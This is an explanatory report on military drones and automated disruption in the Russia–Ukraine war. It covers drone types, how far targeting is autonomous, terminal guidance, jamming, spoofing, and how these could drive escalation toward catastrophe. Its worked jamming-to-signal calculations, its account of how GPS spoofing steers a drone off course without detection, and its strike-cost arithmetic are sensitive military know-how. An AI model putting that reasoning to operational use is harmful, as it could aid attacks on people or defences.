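# Drones and automated disruption in war, and whether they could lead to escalation or catastrophe

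## What these systems are, and what counts as escalation and catastrophe

A military drone is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle with no crew on board. People steer it over a radio link or a cable, or load a route into it before launch, and onboard software may steer it for part of the journey. Armed forces have flown drones for decades, mostly for surveillance. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, cheap drones that carry explosives have become a main weapon of both armies. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, in *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), attributes 60 per cent of Russian army losses to one small type of drone, though this is Ukraine's own count. Both armies also use equipment that jams, misleads or breaks into the other side's electronics. In 2026 the United States and Iran also used attack drones against each other.

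In almost every case, people set the aim, the area and the kind of target and order the launch, and machines then carry out some or all of the remaining steps. This is human-directed automation. Any danger comes from what people choose to do with these weapons and from unplanned errors and side effects, so it does not depend on a machine having goals of its own.

### Drones and disruption

The small drones behind that Ukrainian figure are first-person-view (FPV) drones. A pilot wearing a headset that shows live video from the drone's camera flies it, usually carrying an explosive, into a nearby target. An ordinary one costs $300 to $400, according to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*. Range depends on battery, load and shape. In July 2026 a Ukrainian border guard unit flew one a record 110 km, which Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's $500 Vyriy FPV drone just flew 110 km*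 (2026) attributes to a denser battery, a warhead of 800 grams instead of the usual 5 kilograms and, probably, a detachable wing. Some pilots steer through a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone. Radio jamming doesn't affect the cable, but most units fly these drones only 15 to 25 km, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026).

A one-way attack drone is a small pilotless aeroplane that flies hundreds of kilometres and destroys itself when it hits its target. Many are based on Iran's Shahed-136, which the Washington think tank CSIS profiles in *Shahed-131 and 136*. Russia builds the Shahed-136 under the name Geran-2. In March 2026, FlightGlobal reported from a Pentagon fact sheet that the American copy, LUCAS, has a range of 804 km and costs between $10,000 and $55,000.

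Interceptor drones are fast quadcopters that ram other drones. Query, in *What Is Ukraine's Interceptor, One of the World's Most In-Demand Drones?*, puts the Ukrainian Sting's speed at about 280 km/h, fast enough to catch a Shahed cruising at roughly 185 km/h. A pilot guides the Sting, and software can lock on to the target during the final approach.

Naval drones are uncrewed boats that carry explosives or, increasingly, other weapons. They can also carry aerial drones. Military Times' *Ukraine is launching strike drones from everything including Black Sea robo boats* (2026) relays Russian accounts of Ukraine's Sea Baby carrying six to eight FPV drones towards the coast.

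| Kind | Example | Range | Price of one | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV | Vyriy 15 | 110 km (record; a basic model flies about 19 km) | about $500 | Euromaidan Press |
| One-way attack | Shahed-136 | 1,000–2,500 km (estimates differ) | $20,000–50,000 | CSIS |
| Interceptor | Sting | up to 37 km (maker's figure) | $1,000–2,500 | Query |
| Naval | Sea Baby | 1,500 km | a few hundred thousand dollars | Military Times |

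Automated disruption interferes with the enemy's ability to see, communicate and steer. Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise, so that a drone loses its satellite position or its pilot's commands. Spoofing sends a false signal, often a false satellite position, that the receiver accepts as true. Deception shows the enemy something false. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how Russia has hung dummy missiles on some Geran drones to make the threat harder for Ukraine to assess. A cyber attack breaks into or overloads the computers and networks on which weapons and commanders depend. All four can work without destroying anything, so the victim has to guess whether a failed system means a malfunction, minor interference or the start of a larger attack.

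### One attack, step by step

Suppose a Ukrainian unit wants to stop supply trucks on a road behind the Russian front. At each step, a machine can share or take over a person's task.

1. Find. A reconnaissance drone films the road and a soldier watches the video. Software may scan the same pictures and mark anything shaped like a vehicle.
2. Identify. The soldier judges whether the shape is a military truck, a wreck or a farmer's lorry. Software handles familiar types of equipment reasonably well, according to Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, but telling a destroyed vehicle from a working one, or a combatant from a civilian, takes a grasp of context that small drones still lack.
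3. Decide. An officer approves the strike. Targeting software may already have ranked the trucks and proposed a weapon; in the American campaign against Iran, Palantir's Maven Smart System sped up this kind of work.
4. Fly. A pilot launches an FPV drone and steers it to the road. Software may hold the course if jamming blocks the satellite signal.
5. Strike. The pilot picks out the truck on the screen. Terminal guidance, software for the last part of the flight, can then keep the drone on that truck even if jamming cuts the link.
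6. Check. Another drone films the result and a soldier decides whether to strike again. Software may compare the pictures from before and after.

Military writers describe the human role by its place in a decision loop. A person is in the loop when the attack cannot continue without that person's decision. A person is on the loop when the machine selects and attacks targets by itself but that person can override it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) records this usage. People are out of the loop when nobody can guide or stop the machine after its release.

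The labels fit individual steps better than whole weapons. The officer who approves the strike on the truck is in the loop. The pilot who has handed the last stretch to the guidance software, and can still break off, is on the loop for that stretch. If jamming then cuts the link, the pilot is out of the loop for the final seconds. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) gives the American definition of an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The drone does not meet that definition even after the link is cut, because the pilot selected the truck.

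"Autonomous" describes a function, such as navigating or choosing a target. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a study from a Stockholm peace research institute, sorts these functions into mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability (working with other systems) and health management (looking after the machine's own condition). A drone may perform one of these functions without human help but need constant help with another.

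As the Shahed developed, better technology gave people more control over its target. Its ancestor is the Israeli Harpy, which searches for enemy radars and dives on one that it detects. The Hoover Institution calls the Harpy basically an autonomous system. Iranian engineers copied it and added satellite navigation, so that the new drone flew to a point a person had chosen before launch. The Gerans that Russia flew in 2022 still worked this way. They could fly for hours with no link to an operator, but they did not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon system, because a person had picked the point they would hit. According to CSIS, Russian engineers then added mobile-phone modems, cameras and, from the summer of 2025, radios that pass signals from drone to drone. These let an operator watch live video and redirect the drone in flight.

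Loose use of the word "autonomous" has already caused confusion. A UN panel of experts reported that Turkish Kargu drones had attacked in an autonomous mode in Libya. *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI*, published by the Washington policy institute CEPA, notes that the panel could supply no evidence for this. It also notes that the drone's maker, STM, says a human operator must order the attack, although software identifies and tracks the target.

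Steckler wrote in August 2026 that the vast majority of drones in the Ukraine war were far from autonomous and that most FPV drones were only as effective as their pilots. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, agrees that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but considers a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them plausible within a few years.

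### Three ways a conflict escalates

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or the extent of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. The definition follows *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), which Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues wrote for RAND, an American research organisation. Its last clause does most of the work. A threshold exists in the minds of the people fighting, so one side can cross a line that only the other side sees. Morgan and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms:

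- Deliberate escalation: a side knowingly crosses a line because it expects to gain. In the First World War, Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the hope of strangling the British war economy.
- Inadvertent escalation: a side acts on purpose but does not expect the other to see the act as crossing a line. In 1950 United Nations forces advanced into North Korea, and China entered the war.
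- Accidental escalation: an error or malfunction that nobody intended raises the stakes. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake, and the Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the following night.

Another case in the RAND study is more relevant to drones because it involved an uncrewed weapon. During NATO's air campaign in Bosnia in 1995, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for a strike on an air-defence target purely because the missiles suited the task. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders read the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation, though nobody in NATO had meant to signal one.

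The mechanisms often follow one another. The bombs on London were an accident, but the raid on Berlin was deliberate, and it contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. Distinguishing them still matters because they need different remedies. Threats may deter a government from escalating on purpose, but they don't stop a government that doesn't realize it is crossing a line. Preventing that requires both sides to make their thresholds clear. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, good training and strict rules on when to fire. These remedies can conflict, since measures meant to deter an enemy may create more opportunities for accidents.

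Automation fits this scheme a little awkwardly, because software can fire exactly as its rules prescribe in a situation its commanders never foresaw. Nothing has malfunctioned, but no leader wanted the shot. The closest RAND term is accidental escalation, which also covers forces that act on purpose but against their leaders' intent. The standard example is the Cuban missile crisis, when American units followed standing procedures that national leaders did not know about.

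*Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, with few historical examples of conflicts that broke out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a serious reason not to overstate the danger of mistakes. The cases from Korea, London and Bosnia are compatible with that argument, because in each of them the fighting had already begun. They give more reason to worry about a mistake that widens a war than about one that starts a war. That worry is narrower but still serious, because drones fly every day in a war that involves a nuclear power.

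### The threshold for catastrophe, and five routes to it

Most escalation stops far short of catastrophe, which here means deaths in the millions or a nuclear exchange. A nuclear exchange counts regardless of its initial death toll because nobody can say where it would stop. Smaller disasters are classed as large-scale harm. Russia launched more than 54,000 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in 2025, according to Just Security, and the deaths from that campaign remain far below the threshold for catastrophe. With a lower threshold, harm that drones already cause would count as catastrophe, obscuring the separate question of whether they could cause something far worse.

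Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, warns that military AI could make it easier to start a conflict, set off accidental escalation, speed up escalation beyond human control and weaken confidence in nuclear retaliation. This report applies those four concerns to drones and automated disruption and adds mass killing, giving five possible routes to catastrophe. In most of them, the deaths would come from escalation to a wider war. Only in the mass-killing route would the drones themselves kill millions.

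- Lower reluctance to use force. Leaders who put none of their own pilots or soldiers at risk may order strikes that they would otherwise have refused, and each strike gives the other side a reason to answer.
- Stray drones. A drone that loses its way, or whose sender nobody can identify, may hit a country outside the war and draw it in.
- Machine-speed exchanges. Automated systems on opposing sides may react to each other faster than people can understand what is happening and step in.
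- Damage to nuclear forces. Drones, jamming or cyber attacks may disable bases, radars or communications that a state needs for its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government that fears losing that ability may be tempted to use its weapons first.
- Direct mass killing. A state or an armed group may send so many armed drones against people that the attacks kill millions without any nuclear weapon.

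## How a drone finds and strikes a target with less human input

A drone that strikes without constant steering needs software to work out where it is, recognise what its camera shows and hold a course to the target. Drones in a group also need a way to divide the work. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 after dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers, describes Ukrainian firms that sell each of these functions as a separate module. A module is a chip with software and sometimes a camera, and is usually smaller than a bar of soap. The main motive is to keep drones working under jamming.

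### Navigation without satellites

The sensors in an inertial unit measure how a drone speeds up, slows down and turns. The onboard computer adds up the accelerations to get the drone's speed, then adds up the speeds to estimate its distance and direction from the launch point. This estimate doesn't rely on any outside signal that an enemy could jam.

The estimate drifts, however, because the computer adds up acceleration to get velocity, then adds up velocity to get position. A small constant error *b* in the measured acceleration therefore becomes a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, puts the estimate 18 metres off after one minute and 1.8 kilometres off after ten.

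Cameras can correct the drift. Visual odometry calculates the drone's movement from how details on the ground shift between successive frames. Map matching finds the drone's position by comparing the view below with satellite and terrain data loaded before launch. Ukrainian long-range drones use map matching to cross a 60 km-wide strip of Russian jamming equipment along the border. Planners often set more than 1,000 waypoints per route to steer the drones around air defences.

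Height affects the two camera methods in opposite ways. Odometry needs details close enough to shift visibly as the drone moves. The American manufacturer Skydio told CSIS that its version at first worked only below 30 metres, and that better software later raised the limit to 300. Map matching suits aircraft that fly high, because satellite pictures show the ground from above. Steckler points out that an FPV drone flying just over the treetops has no comparable reference picture. Poor visibility and fast-changing surroundings weaken visual navigation, and a stored picture goes out of date when snow falls or shelling flattens a village. The best systems combine several kinds of sensor, but each one adds weight and drains the battery, which limits how many a small expendable drone can carry.

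Larger aircraft can use the combination. The American firm Shield AI says that in 2024 it demonstrated its V-BAT reconnaissance drone against seven jammers working at once. According to the company, Ukrainian forces then flew the drone 95 km into contested territory, where it located a Russian air-defence battery and relayed the coordinates for a rocket strike.

A drone that can navigate by itself may still need a person to guide it at the end of the flight. Ukraine's Lyutyi drone, which reportedly accounts for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flies parts of the route by itself. An operator handles most of the final approach, following a minute-by-minute mission plan of 15 to 20 pages.

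### Automatic target recognition

Recognition software processes 30 or more camera frames a second and draws labelled boxes around objects such as trucks and tanks. It detects objects that stand out from the background, classifies them by comparing them with patterns learned from labelled pictures, and tracks them from frame to frame. Each label comes with a confidence score, and an engineer decides how high the score must be before the software reports a target. A lower threshold catches more camouflaged vehicles but also produces more false alarms.

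Sources disagree about how far away drones can recognise targets. CSIS's interviewees said that the range had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in ideal conditions. Three months later, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), a report for the Institute for the Study of War, cited a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years and said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. These sources may both be right about their own equipment, since cameras, targets and weather differ, but a company's best figure is a poor guide to typical performance at the front.

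Part of the difficulty is that the computer on a drone is small. Steckler reports that the best detection models for small onboard chips score roughly 30 per cent worse on standard tests than their laboratory versions, though this figure is not the share of targets a drone would miss. Models that can reason about a scene would handle ambiguous cases better, but they run far too slowly on a drone's hardware for use in combat.

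Decoys are a different kind of problem because an enemy designs them to exploit what the software has learned. Both armies put out inflatable and plywood copies of weapons, lay smoke and hide soldiers under cloaks that mask body heat. US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. CSIS argues that software can pick out decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but it also lists them first among the obstacles to recognition. Both statements can be true if the advantage keeps shifting between the two sides. Ukrainian engineers repeatedly retrain their models on new footage, and a model that has not been trained on the latest trick is vulnerable until they update it.

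Retraining needs data, which Steckler considers scarce. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has data from more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate, but no army has anything similar for unfamiliar battlefields. More data can also create new faults. When researchers trained self-driving cars on crash data, the cars swerved so violently that they crashed more often.

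Ukraine is better placed than most countries to train models that recognise targets. A defence ministry team called Avengers has built a large labelled collection of battlefield footage and lets approved companies train models on selected parts of it. The team tests these models on separate pictures that show, for instance, a tank in a bush or under an anti-drone net. It has found that several small models, each for one type of footage, work better than a single large one.

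More footage would not enable a drone to interpret context. The Ukrainian firm ZIR sells a module that recognises infantry, armour, artillery, trucks, minivans and civilian cars, but the label "minivan" doesn't show whether soldiers or a family are inside.

### Terminal guidance

Once a pilot or recognition software has marked a target in the video, terminal guidance uses the marked patch and each new frame to steer the drone. When the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated this to CSIS, the pilot spotted a moving truck and flipped one switch, and a red square closed around the truck. One algorithm then found the truck in each frame while another flew the drone towards it. A neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline as the view changed.

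Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 or 300 metres, so an ordinary drone loses contact with its pilot just before impact. The Fourth Law's software takes over from the pilot for the last 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), so the drone has already locked onto its target when it enters the jammed zone. The handover also avoids the delay in the video link, which CSIS puts at two to three seconds. A truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres in that time, so a pilot who aims at the truck on the screen is aiming at a spot it has already left.

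A drone can lose its lock on a target. Stepanenko describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks on to an armoured vehicle, turns away at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. Guidance for the last stretch of the flight also doesn't help if the drone never gets that far. The head of one Ukrainian drone company complained in 2024 that Russian jammers stood along the front line instead of near the targets, which made it hard to keep contact with drones after launch. When the signal fails, VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, keeps the drone at the same height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area and the pilot can take over again.

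At 100 km/h, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, and if the link has failed, nobody can call off the attack in that time. A bus could pull up beside the truck and put bystanders at risk, but the drone is still attacking a place and an object that a person has just looked at. A drone that searches an area for its own target may fly for many minutes after the last human judgement, over ground that no one has checked.

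### What the arrival rates mean

The most quoted figures on guidance come from CSIS, whose interviewees estimated that about 10–20 per cent of drones reach their target under manual control and 70–80 per cent with AI-assisted guidance. People from several military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but they have not been tested in a trial, and some of the companies sell the equipment. Guidance would roughly double the success rate of highly skilled pilots, who already succeed 30–50 per cent of the time, and could raise an average pilot's rate fivefold.

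If each drone arrives with probability *p*, an army must launch 1/*p* drones on average for each arrival. That is 6.7 drones at 15 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent, which roughly matches CSIS's statement that guided missions often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The module costs $50 to $100 according to CSIS and $300 according to Steckler. Even at $300, with another $400 for the drone itself, the module cuts the average cost of one arrival from about $2,700 to about $930.

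Guidance makes an even bigger difference when a commander wants to be nearly sure that at least one drone arrives. Two guided drones give a 94 per cent chance of this (1 − 0.25²). Without guidance, it takes about 17 drones to reach the same chance. This calculation assumes that each drone succeeds or fails independently, which overstates the chances for both groups, since one fog bank can stop every drone launched into it.

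A drone that reaches its target does not always destroy it. Ukrainian operators speak of hitting within a "reasonable" radius, which means that the drone will probably strike the tank or trench but not necessarily the spot where a small warhead does most damage. VGI-9 lets the pilot steer the drone towards thinner armour while the link holds. Once jamming cuts the link, the drone heads for the point it locked on to, and the tank may be only disabled or scarred. A drone may also hit a decoy. If, for illustration, one arrival in three destroyed its target, each target destroyed would take an average of 20 drones without guidance and 4 with it. Guidance would still give a fivefold advantage, but anyone who read the 75 per cent arrival rate as a kill rate would overestimate the damage threefold.

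Automatic guidance also lets more people carry out attacks. Flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice, but soldiers learn to use the automatic functions in half an hour to a day.

### Coordination in a swarm

In a true swarm, unlike a group of drones launched together by separate pilots, each drone shares its position and what its sensors detect, and software uses this information to divide the work. For example, one drone searches the north of a field and another the south, while two more attack any target the searchers find. If the enemy shoots one down, the software reassigns its task.

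A swarm's weak point is the communication between its drones. These links replace the link to a pilot, but an enemy can jam them too. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert observed six Russian drones flying as a group with wings of different colours, apparently so that each could recognise the others by camera. Coloured wings are a cheap way to reduce the need for radio, but they work only while the drones can see one another.

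CSIS found only small-scale swarming experiments in Ukraine in early 2025. By August 2026 Steckler still judged swarming immature and noted that at least one pilot still controlled each group. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, who would have a commercial reason to promote swarms, called the state of the technology "overstated". For now, large attacks consist of many drones launched separately, and coordination between them adds little.

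### What the two armies have in use

The Fourth Law's products are the best documented. Dozens of Ukrainian units fly its Lupynis-10-TFL-1, an FPV drone with the company's guidance module. NPR watched a test outside Kyiv in which a pilot selected an old car on a dirt road, waited for the red flash that signals a lock and let go of the control stick. The drone then flew itself to the car. NPR calls the drone autonomous, although the pilot had selected the target.

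The company has told CSIS that it plans to go further, in five stages that begin with guidance and add automatic bomb release, automatic targeting, navigation without satellites, and finally automatic take-off and landing. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* in autumn 2025, its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, said the aim was for a soldier to press a button in a phone app and for the drone to find a target, bomb it, check the damage and fly home. Azhnyuk thought there could be thousands of such systems by the end of 2026. Ukraine's deputy defence minister said at the time that no complete system existed yet, though some devices had parts of it.

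Swift Beat, a company of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, makes the Bumblebee drone. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade described it in March 2026 in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("It is no longer possible to stop the development", 2026). They said the software compares the camera image with a database of targets, locks on and guides the drone to impact, and that the drone can work with or without a pilot. Working without a pilot could mean that the software chooses among several possible targets, or only that it finishes an attack a pilot has begun.

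Russia's V2U is the strongest candidate for a weapon that selects its own targets. Stepanenko does not use the name, but the drones with coloured wings fit the V2U's description. They carry a 3-kilogram warhead up to 80 km and have a laser rangefinder, a good camera and an Nvidia Jetson computer for processing video. They reportedly navigate by the terrain, detect and classify targets, then select one and attack it without an operator's approval. If this description is accurate, the V2U is an autonomous weapon system. In mid-2025 Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 a day, in test groups of two to six.

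| System | What software does | Who selects the target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyutyi | Flies parts of the route | Planners; an operator flies most of the final approach | CSIS |
| Lupynis-10-TFL-1 | Flies the last 500 metres | Pilot | NPR |
| Bumblebee | Recognises the target, locks on, flies the approach | Pilot, when there is one; otherwise unclear | LB.ua |
| V2U (probable identification) | Navigates, searches, selects and attacks | Software, reportedly | Stepanenko |

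Most of what outsiders know about the Russian systems comes from wreckage, which doesn't always show whether a person or software chose the target. The BBC reports that a Ukrainian defence consultant examined a captured Russian drone that neither sent nor received signals. Nobody could have supervised it in flight, but a person could still have chosen its target by loading a destination or a picture of one building before launch, as Russian crews did with the early Gerans. To find out, investigators have to recover the software and work out its instructions. They seem to have done this after a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three people. LB.ua reports that analysis of the debris showed that an AI system on board had selected the target.

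### How many attacks are autonomous

In June 2025 Stepanenko concluded that AI had not yet revolutionised the battlefield. Neither army was using AI drones at scale, one developer said machine vision was still "raw", and both sides were focusing on fibre-optic drones, which don't need advanced software. Stepanenko expected ordinary FPV drones to remain indispensable over the following months because they were cheaper and easier to adapt.

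That verdict is out of date for terminal guidance. One manufacturer described the function as mediocre in 2025, but dozens of Ukrainian units are now equipped with it.

The reports from autumn 2026 on drones that choose their own targets are harder to interpret. In October Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, published Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026), whose title means "Found it, hit it. Already without an operator". However, the remark quoted beneath the title praises software that helps a pilot by recognising a target from a kilometre away, when the pilot may not see it at all, and marking it with a small square. Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026), from the broadcaster's Moldovan service, goes further and reports that both armies use drones that find, follow and destroy targets by themselves,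 but it adds that Ukrainian soldiers say people still make the decision to attack. The English version, Malloy's *Ukraine Tests AI-Powered Drones As Debate Grows Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), reports that military officials say the same and that developers warn fully autonomous weapons are getting closer. These are sister outlets covering one story, so their agreement is little stronger evidence than a single report.

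The statements can all be true if a person approves an attack on a type of target in a certain area and the drone then finds the target. Whether that person has "decided to attack" depends partly on how the phrase is defined. Ukrainian law doesn't resolve this question. CSIS found no official Ukrainian definition of an autonomous weapon, and Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" for anything without a crew.

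Nobody has published a reliable count of autonomous attacks. The available figures cover purchases and launches instead. Ukraine set out to buy 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year, but most such drones only assist a pilot. Russia's 30 to 50 launches a day would come to between 11,000 and 18,000 a year, though that rate dates from a test phase in 2025 and may have risen a good deal since. Steckler writes that each country makes millions of drones annually. Even if software chose the target every time, the Russian launches would be less than 1 per cent of 2 million drones.

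The most defensible estimate is therefore a small minority of attacks, without a specific percentage. Steckler's account suggests an even lower share, stating in August 2026 that all uncrewed systems still needed at least one human pilot. The Zaporizhzhia analysis and the accounts of the V2U contradict the claim that every system needs a pilot, but are consistent with the typical drone needing one. President Zelensky expects this to change soon and has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027.

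The decision to fire could shift from a person to software without any new hardware. The Ukrainian company DevDroid makes remote-controlled machine guns whose software already detects people and follows them with the barrel. The company has left out automatic firing because Ukrainian and Russian soldiers may wear the same uniform and the software might not tell them apart. One of its staff told the BBC that "we can enable it" once soldiers' experience shows when it would be safe.

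## How jamming, spoofing and cyber attack disrupt an adversary

Armies buy guidance modules mainly because jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. How easily jamming cuts that link depends on power, distance and how much the jammer's operator knows about the enemy's radio.

### Jamming

An FPV pilot sends commands on one radio channel, and the drone sends its video back on another. To break the command link, a jammer transmits noise on the same channel. What matters is how strong the noise is, compared with the pilot's signal, when both reach the drone's receiver. Engineers call this the jamming-to-signal ratio, *J/S*. Both transmissions weaken with the square of the distance, so over open ground and with similar antennas:

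*J/S* = (*P*ⱼ / *P*ₛ) × (*d*ₛ / *d*ⱼ)²

Here *P*ₛ is the pilot's power and *d*ₛ the distance from pilot to drone, while *P*ⱼ and *d*ⱼ are the jammer's power and its distance from the drone. If the drone is 5 km from a pilot transmitting at 1 watt and 1 km from a target truck with a 10-watt jammer, the ratio is 10 × 5² = 250, and the drone can't pick out the pilot's commands from the noise.

That result assumes the jammer's operator knows which channel the drone is using. The US Air Force Academy's *Electromagnetic Attack* points out that only noise inside the receiver's band counts. If the jammer spreads its 10 watts evenly over 300 MHz and the drone receives on a 1 MHz band, only one three-hundredth of the power is useful. The ratio of jamming to signal at 1 km drops to 0.83, so the pilot's signal is stronger. JED (2022), an electronic warfare journal, describes such a signal as burning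 through the jamming. With the pilot still 5 km away, the ratio rises to 3.3 when the drone is 500 metres from the jammer and 13 at 250 metres, so the jammer protects only its immediate surroundings.

An aircraft that jams a radar hides best when it is far away, because the radar's echo has to travel out and back and so weakens with the fourth power of distance. A truck that jams a drone's command link, by contrast, is safest from drones that are already close. Guidance software that takes over for the last few hundred metres is therefore very useful to the attacker.

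A jammer's range depends partly on its antenna. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) explains that the dome antennas used to protect trenches and vehicles have a range of only a few hundred metres because they spread their power in all directions. Directional antennas concentrate the power into a beam of 10 to 60 degrees and reach several kilometres, but the operator must know where the drone is. Making the beam ten times as strong multiplies its range by √10, or about three.

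A jammer also gives away its position because it has to transmit. Russian satellites record the coordinates of Ukrainian jammers so that planners can route drones around them or strike them. Ukraine hunts Russian jammers too. Defence Blog's *Ukraine hunts down Russian jammers targeting Starlink satellites* describes one that costs $1.5 million and blocks Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, over 20 square kilometres, a radius of only about 2.5 km. Ukrainian forces have destroyed some of these systems.

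### Spoofing

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the timing of signals from several satellites. Civilian GPS signals carry no proof of where they came from, so a receiver may accept a counterfeit signal that is slightly stronger than the real one. It then calculates a false position without registering any fault.

A drone's autopilot steers by comparing the drone's calculated position with the planned route. Suppose a drone is flying due north when a spoofer shifts its calculated position 500 metres to the east. The autopilot treats this as a navigation error and turns west until the calculated position is back on the route. The drone is now 500 metres west of where it should be, but its onboard readings show it on course. Jamming, by contrast, cuts off the signal, and that loss can trigger an alarm or a switch to another sensor.

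In a simulation for *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025), the drone's estimate of its position was close to the true one at first, then drifted away from it. *SoK* (2022), a review of attacks on the sensors of robotic vehicles, cites a case in which a safety function made matters worse. A commercial DJI drone switched to its return-home mode, and a false position then sent it to the wrong place.

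Inertial sensors and cameras can reveal spoofing, because a sudden jump in the satellite position won't match the movement they measure. *Drones in Distress* (2019) describes the resulting trade-off for the attacker, who can impose a large false shift and risk detection, or a smaller one and stay hidden. Most defences ignore errors of up to 10 metres, which look like ordinary GPS inaccuracy and rarely endanger a single drone. But drones in a swarm steer by their neighbours' positions, and according to *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026), a slight error in one can make others collide.

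### Which steps are automatic

Disrupting a drone's radio link takes three steps: detecting the signal, classifying it and choosing a response. Machines in the field already do the first two. Ukrainian soldiers carry small detectors that warn of approaching drones, and larger systems such as Plastun and Azimuth analyse signals from tens of kilometres away, identify their source and track its direction. Some can trigger a jammer immediately. The aim is to jam only the frequency the enemy is using instead of the whole band, which avoids the three-hundredfold loss in the example above and doesn't disrupt friendly signals.

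Atlas, a system from the Ukrainian company Kvertus, links Azimuth detectors to Mirage jammers. According to the company, one operator can watch the entire front and switch on any of thousands of devices. Kvertus told Rozouvan (*Ukraine's Kvertus develops defence system for ‘neutralising' UAVs at 1,800 m*) that several brigades already used Atlas. It estimated that covering the whole 1,300 km front would take 6,000 jammers and 300 detectors and cost about $120 million, and by August 2025 it had raised a tenth of the money. The company's range figures vary from 1.8 km to 20 km. Some variation is expected because any jammer's range depends on its antenna, the enemy's transmitting power and the distance to the enemy pilot.

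Other systems are newer or less proven. In March 2026 the French company Thales launched Storm 2, a jammer that a soldier wears. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Thales launches Storm 2 UAS jammer for dismounted soldiers* that, in its reactive mode, the jammer detects a signal and, depending on the type, starts jamming by itself. The American manufacturer L3Harris (2026) says that several drones carrying its equipment worked together to detect, locate and neutralise threats during a US Army experiment. L3Harris was describing its own product, and a front line has far more signals to sort than a demonstration.

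Jammers don't usually kill anyone directly, which probably makes commanders more willing to let them operate without approval. But a consultant to a Ukrainian military charity told Ukrainska Pravda that soldiers misuse most of this equipment or harm their own side with it, for example by jamming their own drones.

### The contest in Ukraine

In 2022 and 2023 most Russian FPV drones used radio on a few standard frequencies, and most long-range drones navigated by satellite. Ukrainian jammers worked well against both. Russian engineers responded by using a wider range of radio frequencies. By August 2025, in one part of the front, 20 per cent of drones flew on 400–490 MHz, 30 per cent on 720–1,020 MHz and the rest on 2.1–2.3 GHz. Ukrainian specialists took apart the drones they had failed to jam, checked which frequencies the chips could reach after a software update, and ordered jammers for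 those frequencies in advance. They could never order enough, because no single jammer covers every frequency.

Drones guided by fibre-optic cable have no radio signal to jam. In spring 2025 the Russian drone unit Rubicon used them against Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region and damaged or destroyed hundreds of vehicles within weeks. The Ukrainians ran short of supplies and retreated. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* states that most Russian FPV drones now use cable, but its figure of 60 per cent covers only certain key sectors, so the share along the whole front may well be lower. Chinese shipments of optical fibre to Russia grew from about 190,000 km in May 2025 to 530,000 km that August.

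Other drones can cut a drone's control cable as they cross its path, so most systems carry a radio as a backup, Euromaidan Press (2025) reports. Russian forces fitted smuggled Starlink terminals to drones that were too far away to control by cable. With Starlink, the Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood with an average range of 30 km, could hit trucks up to 100 km behind the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026).

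On 1 February 2026 SpaceX switched off every Starlink terminal in Ukraine that was not on a list approved by the Ukrainian government. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, estimates that this made Russian drone attacks near the front 20–40 per cent less effective. Russia turned increasingly to mesh radio, in which each drone passes on signals for the others, so an enemy has to jam many drones at once to break the network. Some Shahed-type drones now also carry jammers to disrupt Ukrainian interceptors, with mixed early results.

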